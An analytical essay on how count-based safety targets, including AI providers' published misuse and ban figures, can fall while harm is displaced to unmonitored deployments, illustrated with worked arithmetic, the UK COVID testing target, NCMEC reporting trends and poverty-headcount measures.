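# Count-based safety targets and the displacement of risk to unmonitored AI deployments

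## What a count-based safety target measures

A count-based safety target sets a maximum number of harms or cases for an organisation, such as 200 flagged misuse cases a quarter or zero known faults still open after ninety days. Governments, hospitals, schools and police forces have used such targets for decades, and companies that run AI models now publish figures on which similar targets could be based. These figures can fall because harm has fallen or because it has moved to people, times, places or systems that nobody counts.

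Suppose an AI provider flags 400 cases of misuse in one quarter and 200 in the next, and reports the drop. A reader cannot tell whether misuse fell, because several different changes could have produced the same count. The provider's safeguards may have permanently stopped half the offenders, or those offenders may have switched to a model that anyone can download and run at home. The provider may also have reset its classifier (a program that scores text for likely violations) to flag only the highest-scoring cases, or it may have lost half its customers.

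### Harm, risk and residual risk

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", and residual risk as the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*), but the Act also covers fundamental rights, which the guide leaves out.

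ISO's general vocabulary for organisations, whose text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", good or bad. Under that definition, a company can treat a risk by sharing it with another party through a contract, which makes the company's own objectives safer no matter who ends up hurt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the product-safety definition for the most advanced AI systems and excludes risk transfer from mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm. That seems right here too, since a company that has handed a harm to somebody else has not prevented it. The ISO vocabulary is still useful for its point that residual risk can include risk nobody has identified, which means a list of known faults is at best part of the residual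 risk.

In the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system (a legal category with its own duties) to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The Article sets no number. It requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, and a provider could choose a count as one of these but doesn't have to. The residual risk is that of one AI system, so if users abandon that system and do the same damage with another product, the first provider's residual risk goes down.

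### Harms that occurred, harms flagged and cases remaining

"The number of harms" can mean three different things. Suppose people misused a model 1,000 times in a quarter, the monitoring system flagged 400 of those uses, and staff had dealt with all but 30 of the flagged cases by the end of the quarter. The number of harms that occurred is 1,000, though in practice nobody knows this figure. The flagged-harm count, the number of harms that a monitoring system has detected and recorded, is 400. The remaining-harm count, the number of cases that don't yet meet a chosen criterion (here, being closed), is 30. Staff can bring the remaining-harm count to zero by closing files faster, without changing the number of harms that occurred.

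In practice, some flags are mistakes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates how often its content removals are correct, a measure it calls enforcement precision. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put this at around 91% on Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026, so in a count of removals, roughly one in eleven is of content that broke no rule.

There is no settled definition of a single case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model spreads across many separate deployments. It also cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure does not apply directly to misuse, which is different from a production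 incident, but it gives some idea of how much an automated count can leave out.

### Counts, rates and severity

A count is the number of events. A rate is that number divided by something, usually the amount of use. If the provider in the opening example had 40 million conversations in the first quarter and 10 million in the second, its rate of flags doubled from 10 to 20 per million conversations, even though the count halved.

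Rates can also mislead, depending on the denominator. For years Facebook reported the share of removed hate speech that its own systems had found before any user complained, and this share rose from 23.6% to over 97%. The denominator included only content that Facebook removed, so the rate could be high even if its systems and users both missed a lot of hate speech. Facebook (2021) acknowledged this and told readers to look at prevalence instead, which is Meta's term for the share of all content views that it estimates were of rule-breaking content. Meta estimates prevalence from samples of views, so it includes content that the company failed to catch.

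A small rate can also correspond to a very large count. Meta reported that in one quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on its two platforms. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. This is presumably why the company also has a measure that its *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes as an estimated count rather than a percentage.

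Unlike a count or a rate, a severity-weighted total reflects how bad each event is. It multiplies each event by a weight for the damage done and adds up the results. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) offered a formula of this kind, in which total impact equals the views of violating content times the impact per view. If one quarter has 300 minor cases at weight 1, and the next has 100 minor cases and 5 grave ones at weight 100, the count drops from 300 to 105 while the weighted total doubles from 300 to 600. The obvious weakness is that someone has to choose the weights. Facebook's head of data analytics wrote that views are relatively easy to count and that impact is much harder to gauge. Using the prevalence measure avoids this problem by assuming that impact is proportional to views.

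### What AI providers and platforms publish

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). The figures count closed accounts, so one person with fifty banned accounts is counted fifty times. Anthropic does not publish the total number of accounts or conversations alongside them, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

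The counting rule, which determines which flagged events enter the reported number, also seems to have changed. Until mid-2025, the stated ground for action was a breach of the Usage Policy. Later editions add breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported regions. Someone who opens an account from a country that Anthropic does not serve has broken a rule but has not necessarily harmed anybody. The new wording may only describe what the company did all along, and it cannot explain the nearly eightfold rise in 2026, because the previous edition already used it. More use, more abuse, better detection and bulk registration of fake accounts could each explain that rise. The share of contested bans overturned on appeal also rose over the same interval, from about 3% to about 11%.

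Reports of child sexual abuse material show similar problems with units. Anthropic sent 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 "reports". For the first half of 2025 the company described only hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known images. From the second half of 2025 it also named classifiers that can recognise new images, but these don't account for most of the growth, since 12,614 of the 2026 reports came from hash matches. The company says this detection runs on its "first-party services", so the count should be read as covering those.

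OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the same body for the same six months of 2026. The two companies have different numbers of users and may count reports differently, so these totals don't show that OpenAI's models attract eight times as much of this abuse as Anthropic's. OpenAI (2025) explained that it may file several reports on one user or one piece of content, and that its total includes follow-up reports.

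Meta's figures are useful here because the company publishes a count and a sampled rate for the same platform. In the second quarter of 2026 violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook, or about 2,000 to 2,100 views in every million. And in early 2025 the count and the rate came apart. Meta had raised the confidence its automated systems needed before they removed a post, and had switched some of them off for repair. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded fewer removals across a range of policy areas, partly for that reason. Over the same months the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%, and bullying rose slightly too. Meta stressed that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States and that prevalence for most kinds of violation had barely moved, whereas Engadget's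 *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* led with the two increases. Both descriptions are accurate. Somebody who had only the removals, however, could not have arrived at either. (One of the counts, for organised hate, fell because of a software bug.)

A sampled rate is better evidence than a count of removals, but it still depends on the people who label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) showed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and attributed it to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work.

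These published figures describe what happened in a past period, and none is a binding target. The law requires companies to report certain incidents, but these reporting duties do not limit the number of incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act gives a provider 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, while California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A published figure can still become an informal target once executives, customers or regulators begin to compare it from one period to the next.

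### Why organisations choose counts

A count of bans or removals is attractive because it comes from a log the company already keeps, while measuring prevalence requires drawing a sample and paying somebody to label it. Counts also look comparable between quarters and between companies, even where the units differ, as they do in the child-safety reports. Finally, counts are hard to dispute. A critic can more easily challenge a severity weight of 100 than a total of 11.4 million closed accounts.

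Goodhart's law is relevant when such a number becomes a goal. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The popular version, worded by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in the 1970s that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt it. He added that using the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

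### Displacement and unmonitored deployments

This distortion can take the form of displacement, in which a measure or target causes harm to move to people, times, places or systems that the measure does not cover. In the opening example, displacement occurred if people blocked by the provider's safeguards did the same thing with a downloaded model, but the provider's figure of 200 would still be accurate.

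Displacement differs from false reporting, in which staff log 400 cases and publish 200. An auditor with access to the log would catch the false report but would find nothing wrong after displacement. Displacement also differs from missed detection, in which the misuse continues inside the monitored service and the classifier fails to flag it, as must have happened more often on Facebook after Meta raised its thresholds. Reviewing a random sample of the service's conversations would reveal this misuse, but not misuse that has moved elsewhere. In an ordinary failure to improve, the safeguard does not work, so the harm stays where it was and an honest count stays near 400.

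Because the definition says "caused by", growth in the misuse of downloadable models is not displacement if it would have happened anyway, even if the provider's own numbers improve in the same quarter. Displacement can also be partial. If the provider blocks 200 people and 50 of them carry on elsewhere with equally harmful results, total harm has still fallen by 150 cases. The reverse of displacement can also occur, when harm falls in places that the measure did not cover. Researchers call this a diffusion of benefits. The ISO vocabulary has no entry for displacement, but a related note says that treating a risk can create new risks or modify existing ones.

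For AI, the places that a measure does not cover are mostly deployment surfaces, the channels through which people use a model. Examples include a chat app, a programming interface, a cloud reseller, a company's internal tools and downloaded weights (the trained parameters that make up the model). A deployment is unmonitored if the party that reports the count cannot see, or does not review, how people use the model there. If a bank runs a model on its own servers, the deployment is unmonitored from the developer's side even if the bank logs every query. The same may be true where a contract stops the developer from keeping prompts and outputs. Sidhu and colleagues describe the signs of harm as scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and application developers, with no single actor able to see them all.

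## How a count can fall while total harm does not

When an operator can see only some of its deployments, its count of flagged harms depends on five quantities for each deployment surface, only two of which affect how much harm occurs.

### The accounting identity

For a deployment surface i, let Nᵢ be the number of uses in a period and hᵢ the harm rate, which is the average number of harms per use. Multiplying the two gives the harms on that surface, and adding up the surfaces gives the total:

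Total harm = Σ (Nᵢ × hᵢ)

The count has three further factors. Coverage, cᵢ, is the share of use that monitoring examines. The detection rate, dᵢ, is the share of harms within examined use that monitoring flags. The last factor, kᵢ, is the share of flags that the counting rule includes in the reported number.

Flagged-harm count = Σ (Nᵢ × hᵢ × cᵢ × dᵢ × kᵢ)

The formula assumes that harm is equally common in reviewed and unreviewed use, which is true if reviewers pick conversations at random but probably false if customers can opt out of review. It also leaves out mistaken flags. A provider that flags fewer conversations by mistake will report a lower count, which is an improvement in accuracy but not a reduction in harm.

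Suppose surface A is a chat app with 10 million uses and 100 harms per million uses. The operator examines every use, detects 80% of the harms and reports every flag, so A has 1,000 harms and 800 flags. Surface B is a version that customers run on their own servers. It has 2 million uses at the same harm rate and nobody examines them, so B has 200 harms and no flags. Total harm is 1,200, and management sets a target of 400 flags. The operator could reach this target in seven ways.

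| What changes | Flags | Harms on A | Harms on B | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| A's harm rate halves | 400 | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Half of A's use stops and nothing replaces it | 400 | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Reviewers examine only half of A's use | 400 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Detection on A falls from 80% to 40% | 400 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
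| The counting rule admits half of A's flags | 400 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 5 million average uses move from A to B | 400 | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| The riskiest 2 million uses move to B, where their harm rate doubles | 400 | 500 | 1,200 | 1,700 |

Management presumably wanted to halve the harm rate. Losing 5 million uses, half of A's total, reduces harm by the same amount, but nearly all of those uses were harmless.

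Lower coverage, worse detection and a narrower counting rule leave total harm at 1,200 in this arithmetic. In practice, lower coverage and worse detection could increase harm, because a provider uses flags to block requests and close accounts. If it stops monitoring, some of the people it would have banned continue their misuse.

Several small changes can also combine to reduce the count sharply. If all five factors on A fell by 13%, the count would halve, but harm on A would fall by only 24%, and total harm would fall by that amount only if the lost use did not move elsewhere. The count can even rise while harm on A falls. A provider that reduces harm on A by 10% and raises detection from 80% to 100% would report 900 flags instead of 800, missing its target by more than before.

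### What happens when use moves

Moving 5 million average uses from A, the monitored service, to B, the unmonitored one, removes 500 harms from A and adds 500 to B. The count halves, but total harm stays the same.

The last row of the table shows a worse case, in which the riskiest 2 million uses move from A to B. On A, these uses have a harm rate of 250 per million and account for 500 of the 1,000 harms. B has no refusals or account bans to restrain these users, so their harm rate doubles to 500 per million and they cause 1,000 harms there. Total harm rises by 500, although the operator has reported a 50% improvement.

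Using a rate instead of a count exposes only one of these two moves. When average uses leave, A still has 80 flags per million uses, so the rate shows no improvement. When the riskiest uses leave, A's rate falls to 50 flags per million because the remaining users were safer to begin with. A lower harm rate is therefore good evidence of improved safety only if the mix of users and uses has stayed roughly the same.

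The uses that a safeguard drives off one surface rarely all reappear on another. Suppose the uses driven off surface A caused R harms, a share s of them reappears on B, and their harm rate there is m times what it was on A. Total harm then changes by R × (s × m − 1). In the last row of the table, R is 500, s is 1 and m is 2, so total harm rises by 500. If only a quarter of the uses reappeared, it would fall by 250, to 950. When the harm rate doubles, total harm falls as long as fewer than half of the uses reappear, so driving risky users away can be well worth doing even when some of them carry on elsewhere. The count is 400 flags whatever s and m are.

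### A changed counting rule: 100,000 COVID tests a day

Britain's COVID testing target shows how far a counting rule can change a reported figure. Ministers wanted a high number rather than a low one, so the pressure was to count more things as tests. On 2 April 2020, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, set a goal of 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. The country was then doing about 10,000 a day, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus* report on the outcome. At the deadline, Hancock announced 122,347.

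Full Fact's *Has the government really hit 100,000 tests a day* shows that that total included 27,497 kits the government had posted to people's homes and 12,872 it had sent to satellite sites such as hospitals. These kits had not necessarily been used yet. Without them the total was 81,978, so including them raised it by about half. The number of people tested was lower still, at 73,191. The trade magazine HSJ reported that the government had changed its counting method to hit the target.

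Norgrove (2020), then chair of the UK Statistics Authority, asked Hancock to clarify whether the target meant testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested. In a blunter second letter, quoted by PoliticsHome, he said the government seemed to want to present the biggest total it could, "even at the expense of understanding". Full Fact pointed out that government data published in July showed laboratories had processed fewer than 100,000 tests on 30 April.

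Still, testing grew from 10,000 tests a day to about 82,000 in four weeks, and the target may well have contributed to that growth. The counting rule only had to add the last 18,000. Similarly, a safety team with 450 flags and a target of 400 could close the gap by no longer counting low-confidence flags.

### Falling coverage: reports of child abuse material

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of child sexual abuse material through its CyberTipline. US law requires platforms to report material they become aware of but does not require them to search for it, so the number of reports depends heavily on which platforms search.

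*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) models reporting as a chain from illegal incidents to detected, reported and uniquely actionable ones. Apple, one of the few large companies in the study that did not scan uploads proactively, filed 267 reports in 2023. The company behind the largest server on Mastodon, a decentralised social network, filed 16, or one for every 15,000 active users. Social media as a whole had almost eight reports per 1,000 accounts. People do trade such material on the wider network that Mastodon belongs to.

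Grimm thinks growth in the number of accounts was probably the main reason reports rose over the previous decade. But he also found that reports per 1,000 accounts rose from about one to almost eight. Account growth can't explain that increase, so harm rates, coverage, detection or reporting rules must have changed as well.

Reports to NCMEC then fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC's chief legal officer explained the fall to Congress in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (Souras, 2025). In 2024 NCMEC had begun to let large platforms bundle their reports on a single viral event, such as a meme, and only Meta did so. Once NCMEC unpacked the bundles, the 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million incidents. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop, and that part of the drop is not evidence that abuse fell. Meta (2026) agreed in a letter to Senator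 Chuck Grassley that grouping viral content had contributed significantly to the fall.

That leaves about 7 million missing incidents. Souras gave three causes. Meta had stopped reporting a handful of images that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition, and this removed at most 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each submitted at least 20% fewer reports than the year before, without explanation. She thought the "most probable" cause was end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Facebook made it the default in Messenger between December 2023 and the summer of 2024, and reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents that year, even after NCMEC adjusted for the bundling and the change in reported images.

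NCMEC (2025) insists that the decline was not caused by the crimes stopping. This is very likely right, since the drop was concentrated in one company and coincided with the loss of access to messages, but it is an inference. Grimm found no data on how much of this material exists or how much the platforms miss, and Meta, which publishes prevalence for other kinds of violation, had published none for this one. The missing reports also varied in seriousness. Grimm cites a sample of 150 reported accounts, of which Meta judged that more than 75% showed no malicious intent. These included people who shared an image in disgust and teenagers who exchanged pictures consensually.

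Encryption could lower the count even if the same people kept sending the same files through the same app, because Facebook could no longer read them. There is no sign that Facebook encrypted Messenger to improve its figures. Souras supports encryption as a protection for privacy but objects to its use without adequate safeguards for children.

The total for 2025 looks calm by comparison, at 21.3 million reports in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. (This counts reports, so it compares with the 20.5 million and not with the 29.2 million.) Several factors had in fact shifted a great deal:

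- Reports of online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, rose from 546,000 to 1.4 million, partly because a 2024 law made such reports compulsory.
- Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI training data, with no usable information about an offender or a victim.
- Meta expanded its scanning on Instagram, which by its own account caused a temporary influx of duplicates.

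In 2024, only 67,000 reports had any link to generative AI. Without Amazon's submissions, the 2025 total for all reports would have been about 20.2 million, slightly below the 2024 total. Under a target for the total number of reports, an extra duplicate would have counted the same as an extra child in danger.

### Why people do this without bad intent

A count can fall without total harm falling even when nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an economic model in which ordinary, conscientious workers neglect whatever their employer cannot measure, which is a mechanism for Goodhart's law.

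Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure performance on only one. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail.

1. The builder divides his effort between the two tasks. The personal cost to him depends only on his total effort, so an hour on one task tires him as much as an hour on the other.
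2. He isn't lazy. Up to a certain amount of work he needs no extra reward, because he takes some pleasure in the job.
3. The homeowner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured performance.
4. If α is zero, the builder doesn't mind how he splits those hours, so the homeowner can simply ask for a sensible mix and get it.
5. If α is above zero, an hour spent on finishing early earns money and an hour spent on careful work earns nothing. Both hours cost him the same, so he puts all his effort into speed.
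6. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job with no care at all is worthless to the homeowner. She therefore does best with α at zero, even if punctuality is easy to measure and the builder doesn't mind risk.

The sixth step relies on two strong assumptions, that the tasks compete hour for hour and that total neglect of one ruins the whole job. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases, which they apply to teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If measurement of the first task is perfectly reliable, the best bonus is

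α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the worker's marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort crowds out. Suppose an extra hour is worth 10 on the measured task and 30 on the unmeasured one, and each extra measured hour crowds out half an unmeasured hour. The formula gives 10 − 15 = −5, so the employer should offer no bonus, even though the measured work is valuable.

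Suppose an hour of engineering would prevent 10 harms on surface A or 20 on surface B. The hour on A removes 8 flags and the hour on B removes none, so a team with a flag target will work on A. That work does prevent real harms, but the same hours would have prevented twice as many on B.

So far the model explains why staff neglect B. To explain why use moves from A to B, we need to add an assumption that Holmstrom and Milgrom don't include, that somebody working on A can send use to B. Halving a harm rate might take months of engineering, but an account manager might need only an afternoon to agree to a difficult customer's request for a private deployment. She then has a satisfied customer and fewer flags, and she receives no figures from B that would make her reconsider.

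Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with evidence about pay. For example, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. They argue that a salaried manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. This evidence about how firms write contracts fits the model, but it doesn't show how much harm a safety target would move.

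### Who moves the use

It matters whether the operator, its customers or banned users cause the movement, because each is likely to move different uses.

An operator can choose which uses to move to a separate deployment. If it moves a whole region or product line, the result may resemble moving 5 million average uses. If it moves the accounts that generate the most flags, the result will be closer to the last row of the table, whatever reason the operator gives. The operator has records of these decisions, so an auditor can ask for them.

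Customers may leave because another surface is cheaper, or because they don't want a supplier to read their data. There is no reason to expect these customers to be riskier than average, and a hospital or a bank may well be safer. Some would have left even without the safety measure, so their departure isn't displacement. Distinguishing them from customers the measure drove away takes statistical tests and a comparison group.

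If the bans were accurate, banned users are a risky group because they were selected for misuse. They are also the hardest to follow. The provider can see that an account is closed, but not whether its owner gave up, opened another account under a false name or downloaded a model to run at home. In the last case, surface B doesn't belong to the provider, so adding up the harms on all the provider's own surfaces would still miss the harm there.

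### Sorting the cases by who is hurt and how

The accounting identity records where harm occurs. *Risk Versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies on health and environmental policy, instead sorts side effects by whether the new risk is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
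| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

A medicine that cures one illness but causes another in the same patient creates a risk substitution. If air pollution controls produce hazardous solid waste near somebody else's home, the result is a risk transformation.

Most of the A and B cases fall in the top row. If fraudsters leave a monitored chat app for a downloaded model and keep cheating the same pool of victims, that is a risk offset. If they turn to victims in another country, it is a risk transfer. (Risk transfer here does not mean the sharing of risk by contract that the ISO vocabulary allows.) A provider that looks only at harm to its own users would miss the transfer.

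The bottom row covers side effects that the identity leaves out. A filter that blocks dangerous medical advice may also stop the same users from getting advice they need, which is a substitution. ID checks that keep fraudsters out may put honest customers at risk of having their passports leaked, which is a transformation. These cases need severity weights, because adding leaked passports to frauds gives a meaningful total only after someone decides how bad each one is. The typology excludes cases in which coverage, detection or the counting rule changed, because a change in measurement does not itself create or move a risk.

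## Targets for the number who remain: poverty lines and test pass marks

A remaining-harm count falls by one whenever a case crosses the chosen line, however close it started. Governments have set such targets for poverty, where the line is an income, and for schools, where it is a pass mark. Economists have worked out which cases an organisation would deal with first if it cared only about the count, and they have also studied what happened in schools.

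### The poverty headcount and what it leaves out

The headcount is the number of people whose income is below a poverty line. The headcount ratio, or poverty rate, is that number divided by the population. In the early 1970s economists argued mainly about where to draw the line. The economist Amartya Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, asked how to combine the incomes of everyone below it into one figure once the line is drawn.

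Sen proposed conditions that any poverty measure should meet, and *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) singles out two of them. Monotonicity requires measured poverty to rise when a poor person's income falls. The transfer condition requires it to rise when a poor person gives income to someone who is also poor but better off. The headcount fails both, because it stays the same when a poor person loses income and can fall when a transfer lifts the recipient over the poverty line.

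If five people have incomes of 2, 8, 9, 12 and 20 and the poverty line is 10, moving 1 from the poorest person to the person with 9 leaves the poorest with 1 and brings the other up to the line.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 2, 8, 9, 12, 20 | 1, 8, 10, 12, 20 |
| Headcount | 3 | 2 |
| Summed shortfall below the line | 11 | 11 |
| Squared-gap index | 0.138 | 0.170 |

The headcount has fallen by a third, although the poorest person has lost half of a tiny income. The summed shortfall is unchanged because that loss equals the other person's gain. Only the last row shows that poverty has got worse.

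The squared-gap index belongs to a family of measures that James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published in 1984. Thorbecke had been advising Kenya on a development plan aimed largely at malnutrition, and he wanted a measure that reflected how far short of food a household was. The general formula is

P_α = (1/n) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

Here n is the whole population, z is the poverty line and yᵢ is the income of poor person i. The sum runs over poor people only. Each bracket is one person's gap, meaning the shortfall as a share of the line. The exponent α sets how much extra weight the deepest poverty gets:

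- With α at 0, every poor person counts as 1, and the formula gives the headcount ratio.
- With α at 1, each person counts in proportion to the gap. This is the poverty gap index, which is 0.22 both before and after the transfer.
- With α at 2, a person with twice the gap counts four times as much. This is the squared-gap index.

In the example, the three gaps are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.69, and dividing by the five people gives an index of 0.138. After the transfer, the gaps are 0.9 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.85, and the index is 0.170. The poorest person accounts for over 90% of the index in both cases.

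The headcount falls only if an income of exactly 10 counts as not poor. Foster and colleagues use that convention in their 2010 article, but Sen and the original 1984 paper counted people on the line as poor. The choice matters little here, since a transfer of 1.01 would reduce the headcount under either convention.

Whether the person with 10 still counts as poor matters more for the index Sen proposed, H × (I + (1 − I) × G), in which H is the headcount ratio, I is the average gap among the poor and G is inequality among the poor, measured by the Gini coefficient. If that person still counts as poor, the transfer raises Sen's index from 0.31 to 0.34. If not, the index falls to 0.29, although the poorest person is worse off. So even on a measure designed to correct the headcount, someone can get a better result by moving a case over the line.

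### How a planner would spend the money

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, asked how a planner would spend a fixed budget under each poverty measure. The planner knows everyone's income and can give any sum to any poor person, but cannot take money from anyone.

A planner who wants the lowest headcount first helps the poor people closest to the poverty line, then works downwards until the money runs out. A planner who wants to minimise the squared-gap index raises the poorest people to a common level before giving anyone else anything. The poverty gap index is no help in choosing between these approaches, because it falls by the same amount however the planner divides the money, as long as nobody receives more than they need to reach the line.

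Suppose the planner has a budget of 3 for the five people above. To minimise the headcount, the planner gives 1 to the person with 9 and 2 to the person with 8. The headcount drops from 3 to 1, and the person with 2 gets nothing. To minimise the squared-gap index, the planner gives all 3 to the person with 2, whose income rises to 5. The headcount stays at 3, but the squared-gap index falls to 0.06, compared with 0.128 under the first plan. The summed shortfall is 8 under both plans.

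Bourguignon and Fields show that the best plan under Sen's index can be to spend everything on the richest of the poor, everything on the poorest, or some on each. In one of their examples, the poverty line is $20 and the budget is $10.10. The index is lowest if the planner spends ten cents lifting a person with $19.90 over the line and the other $10 on the poorest.

They also point out that the headcount would fall even further if the planner could take money from the poorest and give it to people near the line, which is the transfer in the table. They rule this out by assumption in their model, but nothing in the headcount itself discourages it.

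A planner of this kind may even leave money unspent. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives an example with a poverty line of $1,100, four poor people and a budget of $1,000. The planner spends the first $100 to lift the richest of the four over the line and the next $300 to lift the second richest. The remaining $600 is too little to lift either of the two poorest people over the line, so the planner has no incentive to give it to them because the headcount would not change.

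However, the headcount is easier to defend if being poor involves a loss of its own, on top of the loss from being further below the line. Bourguignon and Fields considered this possibility in a later paper, drawing on Adam Smith's remark that a labourer in his day needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame. Someone who can almost afford the shirt still goes without it. If crossing the line brings a similar benefit, lifting people who are close to it achieves more than the small sums involved would suggest. The argument works best when the line marks a real threshold, such as the cost of an adequate diet or the score needed for a diploma, and is less convincing when the line is just a round number.

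### The first Millennium Development Goal

The most prominent poverty target of recent decades came from the Millennium Declaration of 2000, in which the members of the United Nations resolved to halve, by 2015, the proportion of the world's people with an income below one dollar a day. The target became part of the first of eight Millennium Development Goals.

In *The First UN Millennium Development Goal*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2003) accused governments of diluting the promise they made at the 1996 World Food Summit in Rome to halve the *number* of undernourished people by 2015. The Millennium Declaration instead set a target for a *proportion*, which was easier to meet, and the UN then interpreted it in ways that made it easier still. Pogge calculated how many extremely poor people each reading would allow in 2015, starting from about 1,170 million in 2000.

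| Reading of the target | Poor people accepted in 2015 (millions) | Planned cut from 2000 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the number, starting in 2000 | 585 | 585 |
| Halve the share of world population, starting in 2000 | 694 | 476 |
| Halve the share of world population, starting in 1990 | 883 | 287 |
| Halve the share of developing countries' population, starting in 1990 | 937 | 233 |

The target in the second row is easier to meet than the one in the first because forecasters expected the world's population to grow from 6,071 million to 7,197 million, and a fixed share of a larger population is a larger number of people. Moving the start back to 1990 added ten more years of population growth and counted progress that had already been made, including a fall of roughly 100 million in the number of poor people in China. East Asia and the Pacific had halved its rate of extreme poverty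 by 1999, the year before the Declaration. In the last row, the target is applied region by region, as the UN decided. Pogge approximated this by leaving out the developed countries, where populations were growing more slowly. This final reading required a cut of just under 20%.

Pogge also compared the goal with what the Rome pledge would have required. He put the number of extremely poor people in 1996 at 1,300 million, halved it to 650 million, and concluded that the planned cut after 2000 had shrunk from 520 million to 233 million. This comparison is weaker than the table because the Rome pledge concerned hungry people, a group that overlaps with those living on less than a dollar a day but is not the same.

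In *The MDG Story*, Vandemoortele (2011), who co-chaired the UN group that compiled the goals, defends them. He says the group copied the targets word for word from the 2000 Declaration and had no authority to change them, so the word "proportion" was the governments' choice. Donor countries had already used it in 1996, the year of the Rome summit, when they adopted a goal of halving the proportion of people in extreme poverty.

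The Declaration gave no starting year for the poverty target. According to Vandemoortele, the vague wording hid a disagreement between rich countries, which wanted ambitious targets, and developing countries, which wanted realistic ones. His group settled on 1990 because most of the targets came from 1990s conferences that had used that year as their baseline, and because halving poverty in fifteen years seemed unrealistic.

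This is a fairly good answer to the suggestion that officials quietly made the target easier, but it doesn't refute Pogge's arithmetic. The second reason is close to a concession, since the group chose an earlier baseline partly because a later one would have made the target too hard. Vandemoortele also agrees that the Rome target on hunger was considerably more ambitious than the later one.

More broadly, he defends the goals by arguing that critics mistake their purpose. He says they were meant to help countries set priorities and to give politicians, teachers and journalists something simple to rally around, not as a test for every country to pass. He thinks they did some good in this way, but accepts that nobody can measure the effect precisely, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

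Pogge objected mainly to the level of the target. In *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa* (2009), the development economist William Easterly makes an objection like Sen's to the measure itself. A goal for the poverty rate places a high value on growth that lifts a person over the line and none on growth that leaves a person below it. Easterly could find no rational basis for such extreme weighting.

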